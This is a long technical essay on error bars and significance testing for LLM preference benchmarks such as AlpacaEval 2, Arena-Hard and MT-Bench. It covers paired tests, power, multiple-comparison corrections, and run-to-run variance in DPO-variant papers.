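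The bootstrap treats the benchmark as the population of prompts, and each round simulates drawing a new benchmark from that population. Each prompt is resampled together with its single answer, so the interval covers both question noise and answer noise. More rounds make the percentiles more exact but add no information about the model. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 rounds, and its intervals are still wide on the test set with 45 questions.

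For an ordinary average, the bootstrap gives nearly the same error bar as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary in that case. It is more useful for the length-controlled win rate, for which AlpacaEval 2 reports no error bar. One would refit the regression on the resampled prompts in each round and recalculate the adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues estimate each prompt's difficulty from the whole leaderboard, so those values could stay fixed across rounds.

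### Related prompts

Both the formula and the ordinary bootstrap assume prompts are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they contain several questions about one text or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a text may fail every question about it, so ten questions about one text provide less information than ten about separate texts.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which treats each group as a unit:

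$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

D_c is the sum of the differences between each score in group c and the overall average. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, these differences add up and the clustered standard error grows. It stays close to the simple standard error if the scores are unrelated, because the differences then partly cancel. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points and the simple one 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the error by only 10%.

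MT-Bench has the same structure on a smaller scale, with 160 grades from 80 two-turn conversations. If the two grades in a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the simple formula understates the standard error by a factor of about 1.2. If they always agree, the factor is about 1.4. Arena-Hard has two prompts per topic and two verdicts per prompt. A bootstrap can account for this grouping by resampling whole conversations or topics instead of single scores.

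### Small benchmarks

The normal curve is an approximation, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), that improves with the number of prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 yes/no benchmarks of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal curve contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

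If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, its estimated variance is zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the result were certain. The bootstrap has the same flaw, because every resample also contains 20 correct answers. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes the same zero-width interval in comparisons of two models whose observed differences are all zero. The empirical Bernstein interval avoids this problem by adding a term for the range of possible scores.

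Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for yes/no scores, each of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval contains every true success rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed rate. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval treats all success rates as equally likely before any data are collected. After w successes in n questions, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + w, 1 + n − w), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution, which is 84% to 99.9% in the same example.

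For grouped questions, neither the simple nor the clustered normal interval was reliable in simulations with little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at all the sample sizes tested. Bayesian intervals generally had coverage at least as good as that of the normal intervals even when the prior did not match the simulated data. This is relevant because the choice of prior is a common objection to Bayesian methods.

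Scores that are not averages can need more data for reliable error bars. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are positive with the share of positive items that are flagged. When 10% of items were positive, bootstrap intervals computed from 30 to 100 items rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding small artificial counts to the data before resampling brought coverage to almost exactly 95%.

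These results matter less for the main preference benchmarks than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper might suggest. Their 92.5% is an average that includes success rates near 0 and 1, where the normal curve fits worst. At a true rate of 50% and 100 questions, the normal interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard have several times as many prompts. The warning does apply to small subsets, such as the ten questions in an MT-Bench category. But the Wilson interval can't be used directly there, because MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10 rather than as right or wrong.

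### Three evaluation runs of UAPO

Some papers skip these methods and run the evaluation several times. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed UAPO in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*. This loss trains the model to score preferred answers above a learned threshold for each prompt and the others below it. SimUAPO combines UAPO with SimPO, and SimUAPO-multi trains on three losing answers per prompt instead of one. Under the heading of statistical significance testing, they report three evaluation runs on AlpacaEval 2 for each model. All the models are based on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

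| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 28.868 ± 0.147 | 31.837 ± 0.131 |
| SimUAPO | 28.870 ± 0.223 | 32.257 ± 0.021 |
| SimUAPO-multi | 22.367 ± 0.610 | 40.463 ± 0.254 |

The number after each score is the standard deviation over the three evaluation runs. The scores come with no significance test or p-value. All three runs evaluated the same trained model on the same 805 prompts, so the standard deviation doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts or from retraining the model.

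SimPO's standard deviation of 0.147 may include little noise from variation in the model's answers. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge one model three times on Arena-Hard, the scores differed by at most 0.3 points, a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. The two values are so close that the three runs behind SimPO's figure may have judged the same stored answers again. If so, the figure measures only the judge's consistency.

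Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.147 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.9. Wang, who is not in the UAPO group, gives an example with 100 questions and five runs, in which an estimate of answer noise from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the spread of scores within each question.

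The standard error that AlpacaEval 2 prints is about ten times SimPO's standard deviation over the three runs. For Meng and colleagues' SimPO model, trained from the same starting point, it was 1.4 points on the raw win rate. With an error of that size, the 95% interval for the 31.8% in the table would run from about 29% to 35%. SimUAPO's lead of 0.4 points in raw win rate is about three times that standard deviation, but less than a third of the standard error. SimUAPO-multi's 8.6-point lead is too large to be sampling noise, but its length-controlled win rate is 6.5 points lower than SimPO's.

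The main results in the same paper include a more realistic repetition. Wang, Jia and colleagues' own SimPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 29.0%, while Meng and colleagues had reported 32.1%. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to a different version of GPT. Whatever the cause, the gap of 3.1 percentage points is about 20 times the reported uncertainty of 0.147.

### Standard errors that look like confidence intervals

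A correctly calculated error bar can still mislead readers who mistake what it represents. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, criticises charts whose error bars extend one standard error in each direction. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so. A 95% interval is almost twice as long, so two models' bars that look clearly separate at one standard error may overlap at 95%. Arawjo found that AI companies often leave the bars unlabelled. Anthropic, for example, described some only as the result of "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals.

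Tables in preference-optimisation papers have a similar problem. For SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report an AlpacaEval 2 error of 1.4, in a column headed as a standard deviation, and an Arena-Hard interval of 32.0 to 35.9. A reader could conclude that the AlpacaEval 2 score is more precise, since 1.4 is less than the roughly 2 points on either side of the Arena-Hard score. But the 95% interval for AlpacaEval 2 is ±2.7, which is wider than the Arena-Hard interval.

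*ConfPO* (2025), which proposes a loss that concentrates on tokens the model predicts with low confidence, uses the same column headings. Its Arena-Hard intervals for four SimPO models are identical to those in the SimPO paper, although three of the four scores are different. One model has a score of 13.8 and an interval of 15.1 to 18.0, which does not contain the score. The intervals were probably copied from the earlier table. The UIDPO paper wrongly describes the Arena-Hard interval as a measure of how similar a model's answers are to the baseline answers.

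Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably drawn with edges that fade out, because sharp ends encourage readers to see every comparison as a clear yes or no. Even correct 95% intervals are easy to misjudge. When two intervals of equal length just touch and the scores are independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, well below the usual 0.05 threshold. Two models can therefore differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Arena-Hard's separability measure counts only pairs whose intervals don't overlap, so it is stricter than an ordinary significance test.

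## Testing whether one model beats another

Suppose a group trains models A and B from the same SFT model using different methods. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, A has a raw win rate of 25% and B has 28%. Each score has a standard error of 1.27 points, close to the 1.3 that Meng and colleagues report for a DPO model with a win rate of 24.9%. B's lead of 3 points could come from better training or from chance in the sampling of prompts and answers.

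### Pairing by prompt

The standard error of the lead depends on how strongly the two models' scores rise and fall together across prompts. If ρ is that correlation, then

$$\text{SE}_{B-A} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

The last term comes from the covariance of the two scores. An unpaired test leaves it out, which gives a standard error of √(1.27² + 1.27²), or 1.80 points. With ρ = 0.5, the covariance term cancels one of the two squares and the standard error falls to 1.27. One can compute the paired standard error without estimating ρ by subtracting A's score from B's on each prompt and applying the ordinary formula for the standard error of a mean to the 805 differences.

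The subtraction cancels the question noise that the two models share. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo wrote a poor baseline answer to a prompt, A and B will both tend to score well on it. Answer noise stays in the difference and so limits ρ. If answer noise makes up half of each model's variance, ρ can be at most 0.5 with one answer per prompt. Averaging several answers per prompt raises this limit.

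Wang's rule that the difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as a single score implies that the scores have a correlation of about 0.5. For judged win rates, this value is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. For models like A and B, the correlation has the following effects, in percentage points.

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap | True gap for 80% power |
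|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or an unpaired test | 1.80 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

For the same answers and verdicts, B's lead of 3 points has a p-value of 0.09 in the unpaired test and 0.02 in a paired test with ρ = 0.5. A paired test needs both models' scores on every prompt, so a reader who has only the two published averages is limited to the unpaired test.

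### Overlapping intervals

The 95% interval is 22.5% to 27.5% for A and 25.5% to 30.5% for B. The difference is significant in the paired test, even though many readers would take the 2-point overlap as a sign that the models are equally good. B would need a lead of 5.0 points for the intervals to separate, twice what the paired test requires. Checking for overlap is stricter because it adds the two margins of error in full, as if A's score were too low and B's too high by the whole margin, and ignores the correlation between the two scores.

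Drawing narrower intervals does not solve the problem, because a single error bar per model cannot be right for every comparison. Wang gives the example of two very similar models and a third that is unlike either. The difference between the similar models has a small standard error, while the difference between either of them and the third has a large one. In the table above, a gap of 1.1 points is significant at a correlation of 0.9, but a correlation of 0.25 requires a gap of 3.0 points.

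Miller recommends a separate table listing each pair of models with the difference in their scores, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. A table for ten models would have 45 rows. A paper that proposes one new method could list only the nine comparisons that involve it.

### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

If B's true lead were exactly 2.5 points, the observed lead would fall below the 2.5-point threshold about half the time, so the test's power would be only 50%. To raise the power to 80%, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors in total. This gives 3.6 points for the paired test and 5.0 for the unpaired one. Miller's formula for this minimum detectable difference also covers repeated answers:

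$$\delta = 2.80\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' average scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' answer noise. As before, K is the number of answers per prompt and n is the number of prompts.

Miller uses the formula to argue that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. But the example contains an arithmetic error. If two scores each have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of their difference is 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 questions are enough.

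The leads that papers print in bold are often smaller than these limits. The Llama results table in the SimPO paper bolds SimPO's raw win rate, which is 2.6 points above DPO's. The standard error there is about 1.4 points, so with ρ = 0.5 the smallest significant gap is 2.7 points, and 80% power requires a true gap of 3.9 points. Even if SimPO's true lead were 2.6 points, a paired test would detect it less than half the time. SimPO's length-controlled lead of 3.6 points over R-DPO would probably be significant if its standard error is similar. SimUAPO's raw lead of 0.4 points over SimPO is far too small to be significant.

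Larger benchmarks have the same problem when models are close. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark would have 80% power to detect a true gap of that size. This requires an observed gap of 2.80 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.005, which is much stricter than the usual test. Among 40 comparisons between small open models on four tasks, 11 did not meet this standard, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten did not meet it either.

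That number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject. One pair had a gap of 6.6 points that came mainly from particular subjects, so the number of questions required rose from 432 to 13,621. These adjustments are imprecise because there are only 14 subjects. Benchmarks of chat prompts may have a similar weakness, for example if a method helps only with coding requests.

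Kotawala also warns about a mistake in planning sample sizes. Detecting the difference between success rates of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 shared prompts when the two models' results have a correlation ρ of 0.3. Two common statistics programs, which assume independent groups, give 736 prompts per group. A user who multiplies this by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the correct number, because the variance of a difference includes the noise of both models.

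### The bootstrap, permutation and McNemar's test

For plain averages on hundreds of prompts, dividing the mean difference by its paired standard error is sufficient. Other scores need other tests.

The paired bootstrap resamples prompts and keeps both models' scores on each prompt together, so each round produces one value for B's lead. The lead is significant at the 5% level if the 95% interval computed from these values excludes zero. This method is the natural choice for the length-controlled win rate, provided that each round refits the regression for both models on the same resampled prompts.

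A permutation test assumes that the two models are interchangeable, so either score on a prompt could equally have come from either model. For each prompt, the software randomly swaps the two scores or leaves them in place, with equal probability, and then recalculates the lead. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rounds with a lead at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. The test gives no confidence interval, but it does not rely on the normal curve, so it suits a benchmark as small as MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, the software should swap both grades in a conversation together, because they are not independent.

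McNemar's test applies to yes/no scores and uses only the prompts on which the two models' scores differ. In the earlier coin example, Ann and Ben had different results on 15 coins, ten in Ann's favour and five in Ben's. If they were equally good, each of the 15 would be equally likely to favour either of them. The test statistic is (10 − 5)²/15, or 1.67, and the p-value is 0.20. With so few disagreements, an exact binomial test is safer, and it gives a p-value of 0.30.

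AlpacaEval 2 records probabilities, so McNemar's test would require rounding them to wins and losses. Suppose that after rounding, B wins and A loses on 90 prompts, and the reverse happens on 66. B's lead is still 3 points and the correlation is still 0.5, but the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.055 because rounding adds back the noise that using probabilities had removed.

Graded verdicts such as Arena-Hard's allow the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks favouring each model. Its result can differ from the average score's because a few very large differences affect it less. The guide to the evalstats package, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), includes this test and the paired t-test. For both, it has users check how well the judge matches people on the differences between two conditions instead of on the raw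 scores. A judge could match people's raw scores well just by recognising which prompts are hard.

The choice among these tests usually matters less than whether the test is paired. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts and yes/no scores, four versions of McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap all had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. Their median power ranged from 76% to 79%.

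### A common baseline or a head-to-head comparison

So far, the judge has compared A's and B's answers only with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the test has compared the results. Researchers can instead show the judge A's and B's answers side by side and test whether B wins more than half the time.

Comparing two models directly and comparing each with a shared baseline should agree if a model's chance of winning depends only on its own strength and its opponent's, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats the baseline 25% of the time and B beats it 28% of the time, B should then beat A 53.8% of the time. This prediction fails if the judge's preferences are non-transitive, meaning that it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

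Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles on the AlpacaEval prompts. In four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, did so on 21% to 23%. Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, was part of the cause. But cycles also occurred on prompts where GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdicts after the answers were swapped.

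Most of these cycles cancelled out in the averages. When the judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates of 20 models, but the sizes of the win rates were less consistent. GPT-4 Turbo, as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the win rates had been consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline.

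This matters for DPO variants because they resemble one another. If 8.5% of prompts produced cycles, that would affect about 68 of the 805, while B's lead over A equals a net 24 wins. The cycles need not favour either model, but a different baseline could plausibly change a lead of this size. Both judges in the experiment are old, and a stronger judge may produce fewer cycles.

Comparing every model with a common baseline can also waste prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. On about 500 of them, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat all the others, so those prompts gave little information about how the others ranked. Models in the middle of the ranking made better baselines. Changing the baseline moved the correlation with human rankings by 0.18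 to 0.31, depending on the judge, at least as much as changing the judge did.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then calculated how many prompts a sign test would need. This test counts only the prompts on which two models get different verdicts against the baseline, and it needs 617 of them to detect, with 80% power, that one model does better on 55%. With the most informative baseline, an average pair of models got the same verdict on 39% of prompts, so the benchmark would need 1,012 prompts in total. With o3 as the baseline, it would need 1,372. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 780 prompts with different verdicts. The Wilcoxon test, which uses the strength of each verdict, reduced the total for an average baseline from 1,143 to 930, still more than the 750 available.

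For a paper that proposes a change to DPO, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' advice amounts to judging the new model directly against DPO and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. Comparing all pairs of three models takes no more comparisons than judging each against an outside baseline, but the number grows quickly as models are added. Direct comparison also means doing without the published leaderboard scores, which depend on everyone using the same baseline, but those scores are not needed to show that a new loss improves on DPO.

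### Twenty equal methods

Suppose 20 new methods are exactly as good as DPO, and a separate experiment tests each against its own DPO model at the 5% level. The chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of these false positives would favour DPO, so the chance that at least one new method appears to win is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. If all 20 experiments share one DPO score, the chance of at least one false win drops to about 21%, but false wins then tend to come in groups, because a DPO score that is low by chance makes many methods look better.

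Printing the highest score in bold can mislead, because some method always comes top, even when all are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 1.27 points and any two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 equal methods would on average score 1.7 points above their mean and 3.4 points above the worst. A reader who tested the best against the worst as if the pair had been chosen in advance would often find a significant difference.

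The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. In the running example, the smallest significant gap rises from 2.5 to 3.8 points, and the true gap needed for 80% power rises from 3.6 to 4.9. Restoring the original sensitivity would take 1.9 times as many prompts. For Kotawala's 40 comparisons, it would take 2.11 times as many, and the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It tests the smallest p-value at the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

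The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. For 20 tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit and all smaller ones count as significant. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, only one result is significant under Bonferroni, but three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Because Benjamini–Hochberg gains power by giving a weaker guarantee, it suits a search for methods worth a second experiment, while a paper that announces a new best method should use Bonferroni or Holm.

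No correction can account for tests that a paper leaves out. A group that tries 20 versions of a loss and reports the best has made 20 comparisons, even if its table shows only one. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant causes the same problem. Kotawala calculated that a test valid under constant checking would need about 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro.

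### How often papers test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical tests. A team of 29 experts reviewed the papers, which introduced benchmarks for language models and were published at six leading conferences up to 2024. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* repeats the figure.

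The results section of that review reports that 16.0% of papers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. A paper with error bars but no test counts towards the 16%, so the share that ran a test could be lower. The narrower wording appears later, in the review's recommendations. The coding was also fairly rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

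Bean and colleagues did not review papers that propose training methods, so the 16% is not direct evidence about papers on DPO variants. Practice in those papers is uneven. Ethayarajh and colleagues corrected their tests for multiple comparisons, while the UAPO paper's section on significance contains no significance test. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard deviation with its AlpacaEval 2 scores and a confidence interval with its Arena-Hard scores. Readers can use these for unpaired tests.

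### Effect sizes and equivalence

Many statisticians object to dividing results into significant and non-significant ones, because a strict threshold can lead to opposite conclusions from practically the same evidence. In one of Kotawala's pairs, the models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The usual version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level under the first version but not the second.

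A p-value also depends on both the size of the gap and the number of prompts. A 0.3-point lead for B would be significant with 100,000 prompts, though hardly anyone would choose a method for it, while a 7-point lead would not be significant with 80. A significance threshold fixed in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but a developer choosing between methods needs to know how large the gain is.

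A confidence interval for the difference shows the range of plausible gains. B's lead is 3.0 points with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.5, so B is probably better, but the gain could be trivial. R-DPO's length-controlled lead over DPO in the Llama table was 0.8 points. If the paired standard error was 1.4, the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 3.5. R-DPO could then be clearly worse or clearly better than DPO, so it would be wrong to report that the two perform equally well.

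*Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce judges' biases, can detect improvements of about 4 to 5 points with its 400 test items. It tells readers to interpret a non-significant result as no evidence of an effect at that sample size. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions, shows why this caution matters. An earlier version with three judges reported no effect on factuality tasks, but with 24 judges, only four of the estimates fell within the range that the paper treats as negligible.

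Showing that two methods are equally good requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. At the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise they could always pick one wide enough to pass. *JudgeSense* discloses that its threshold was chosen after the first judge's results were known.

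In the running example, the 90% interval extends 2.1 points on either side of the observed gap. This exceeds an equivalence margin of 2 points, so 805 prompts could never establish equivalence, even if A and B had identical scores. If the two models were truly equal, the test would need about 2,800 prompts to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses equivalence tests to check whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour. A finding of no detected change comes with an estimate of how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan also compares two independent sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Researchers studying preference optimisation could do the same by sampling a second set of answers from the DPO checkpoint and testing it against the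 first. If such tests gave significant results much more than 5% of the time, the error bars would be too small.

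## Variation between training runs and tuning budgets

The tests so far compare two finished checkpoints. If the group in the running example trained A and B again with new seeds, B's 3-point lead might become 1 point or 5. The 95% interval for the lead does not account for this variation, because the same two sets of weights produced every answer.

Like the UIDPO paper, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) mistakes the standard errors that AlpacaEval 2 prints for a measure of "the stability of each preference optimization objective". For six of the eight Llama-3 models in its table, the printed error can be calculated from just the win rate and the number of prompts.

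### What a new seed changes

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the seed determines how the training data are shuffled, the order of the preference pairs and the starting values of a small added layer. The pretrained weights are the same in every run. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), which averages its results over four seeds, uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. It applies dropout, which randomly sets 5% of the inputs to those matrices to zero at each step, so the seed also affects which inputs are dropped. If developers sample new answers to build the preference pairs, changing the seed changes the training data too.

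Fixing the seed does not make training exactly repeatable. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding after each addition makes the sums differ slightly. Over many updates, these differences can grow and produce a different model.

Adding prompts does not average away the variation between training seeds. When a model answers the prompts again, the random changes in its scores are independent from one prompt to the next, so they largely cancel over 805 prompts. Wang points out that this independence fails for training seeds. A new seed changes the one set of weights used to answer every prompt, which can shift many scores in the same direction. With more prompts, that shift can be measured more precisely, but it does not get smaller.

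### Measured run variance

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured how much DPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores vary between runs. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed. They also repeated a longer procedure in which an algorithm, either DRTS or DeltaUCB, first selects the pairs of answers to label. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) has results from three seeds for an iterative version of SamPO, a DPO variant that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. The standard deviation for SamPO below is calculated from its three published scores.

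| What the researchers repeated | Runs | Mean AlpacaEval 2 score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with different seeds | 5 | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| DPO with the same seed | 5 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| Selection of pairs by DRTS, then DPO | 5 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
| Selection of pairs by DeltaUCB, then DPO | 5 | 31.3 | 1.2 |
| Iterative SamPO (length-controlled score) | 3 | 34.5 | 0.6 |

The seeds in the SamPO paper probably produced different checkpoints, because the three models' scores differ on multiple-choice tests as well. The caption calls them "sampling seeds", which could also mean that only the answers changed.

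Retraining may not have caused most of this variation, because each checkpoint also generated new answers. If answer noise makes up half the variance of a score, as in Wang's model of success rates, it would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points at a win rate of 11% and 1.2 points at 33%, enough to account for all the variation in the table. This calculation probably overstates the answer noise somewhat, because it assumes sampled answers and all-or-nothing verdicts. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and an observed 0.6 is compatible with a true value between 0.4 and 1.7. An experimenter could separate the two sources by sampling several answers per prompt from each checkpoint, estimating the answer noise from those, and subtracting it from the variance between runs.

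Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points on their benchmarks as significant. With a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points per run, two runs of the same method would differ by at least that much on AlpacaEval 2 between a third and a half of the time. Their main finding does not depend on this threshold, since DRTS raised the score by 26 points and random selection of pairs raised it by 8.

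On other kinds of benchmark, the evidence on variation between runs is mixed. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, compared with gains of 3.9 to 4.6 points over DPO. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning with exact answers, reports two runs each of SimPO and KTO. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2%, while the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On the 200 questions about sequences of four events, KTO scored 35.0% in one run and 41.5% in the other. That 6.5-point gap is less than two standard errors by Wang's rule, so answer noise could account for most of it.

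Wang suggests a better check, comparing pairs of models that differ only in their training seed. If the seed added no variation beyond the noise from questions and answers, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 0.05 level. More than 5% did on one set of factual questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. The models were not preference-optimised, but the result shows that run variance has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

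### The effect of β and the stopping point

Changing hyperparameters can shift a win rate much more than changing the seed did in the table above. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models of four sizes with DPO, SimPO and their own method, MMPO. For each method they tried three values of β and trained for five epochs, or passes through the training data. Two judges compared the answers with those of the SFT model, the model before preference optimisation, so a score below 50% means they preferred the SFT model.

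Najafi and Fyshe first tuned the hyperparameters by reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer. For every model, β = 0.01 scored best on this measure. But on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, DPO's win rate with β = 0.01 fell from about 44.7% to 11.8% during training, while with β = 0.05 it reached 51.4% late in training.

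Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate, because DPO loss and reward accuracy are both calculated on a fixed set of answers. A model can rank those answers better while shifting probability towards bad answers that are not in the data. It then produces these bad answers when it writes its own. They also recommend several seeds for reinforcement-learning objectives, whose results in their experiments varied erratically as β changed. One objective had win rates of 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% at β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

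The best β also depends on which win rate is used for tuning. Of the five β values in the SamPO paper, 0.01 gave the highest length-controlled win rate (33.1%) but the lowest raw win rate (24.8%). Raising β to 0.5 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 26.7%, while the raw win rate was highest at a β of 0.3 (28.2%).

Stopping training at a different point can reverse a ranking. The next table shows the highest win rates that Najafi and Fyshe found alongside the win rates after five epochs.

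| Model and method | Highest win rate (%) | After five epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters, DPO (β = 0.01) | 71.8 | 53.2 |
| 360 million parameters, MMPO | 67.5 | 65–67 |
| 1 billion parameters, DPO (β = 0.05) | about 51.4 | 51.4 |
| 1 billion parameters, MMPO | 67.3 | 51–54 |

On the smaller model, DPO beats MMPO by 4 points at its best but loses by at least 12 after five epochs. On the larger model, MMPO's lead of 16 points shrinks to 3 or less. A paper that reported only one of these columns could therefore favour either method on the smaller model, and show a large or negligible gain for MMPO on the larger one, depending on which column it chose.

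### Gains over an untuned rival

MMPO would have appeared to lead DPO by about 40 points on the 1-billion-parameter model if Najafi and Fyshe had trained DPO only with β = 0.01, the value that gave the highest reward accuracy, and reported the final checkpoints. They avoided this by showing results for all three values of β.

A comparison can still be unfair when every method is tuned over the same values. Najafi and Fyshe could not replicate SimPO's advantage over DPO, but the largest β they tried was 0.5. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, which makes the differences between answers much smaller, so it needs a larger β. The SamPO paper reports that SimPO collapsed with β = 0.1 over three epochs, and uses 2.5 instead. The failed replication may therefore reflect the choice of β more than the method. SimPO also peaked higher than DPO on the smallest model, at about 37%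 against 16%, although Najafi and Fyshe state that DPO won in all their experiments.

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) give an example where the older method benefited from more tuning. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and combined parts of several DPO variants into a new loss, also called RainbowPO. They reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | One epoch (%) | Three epochs, with DPO and SimPO tuned further (%) |
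|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| SimPO | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| RainbowPO | 48.1 | 51.7 |

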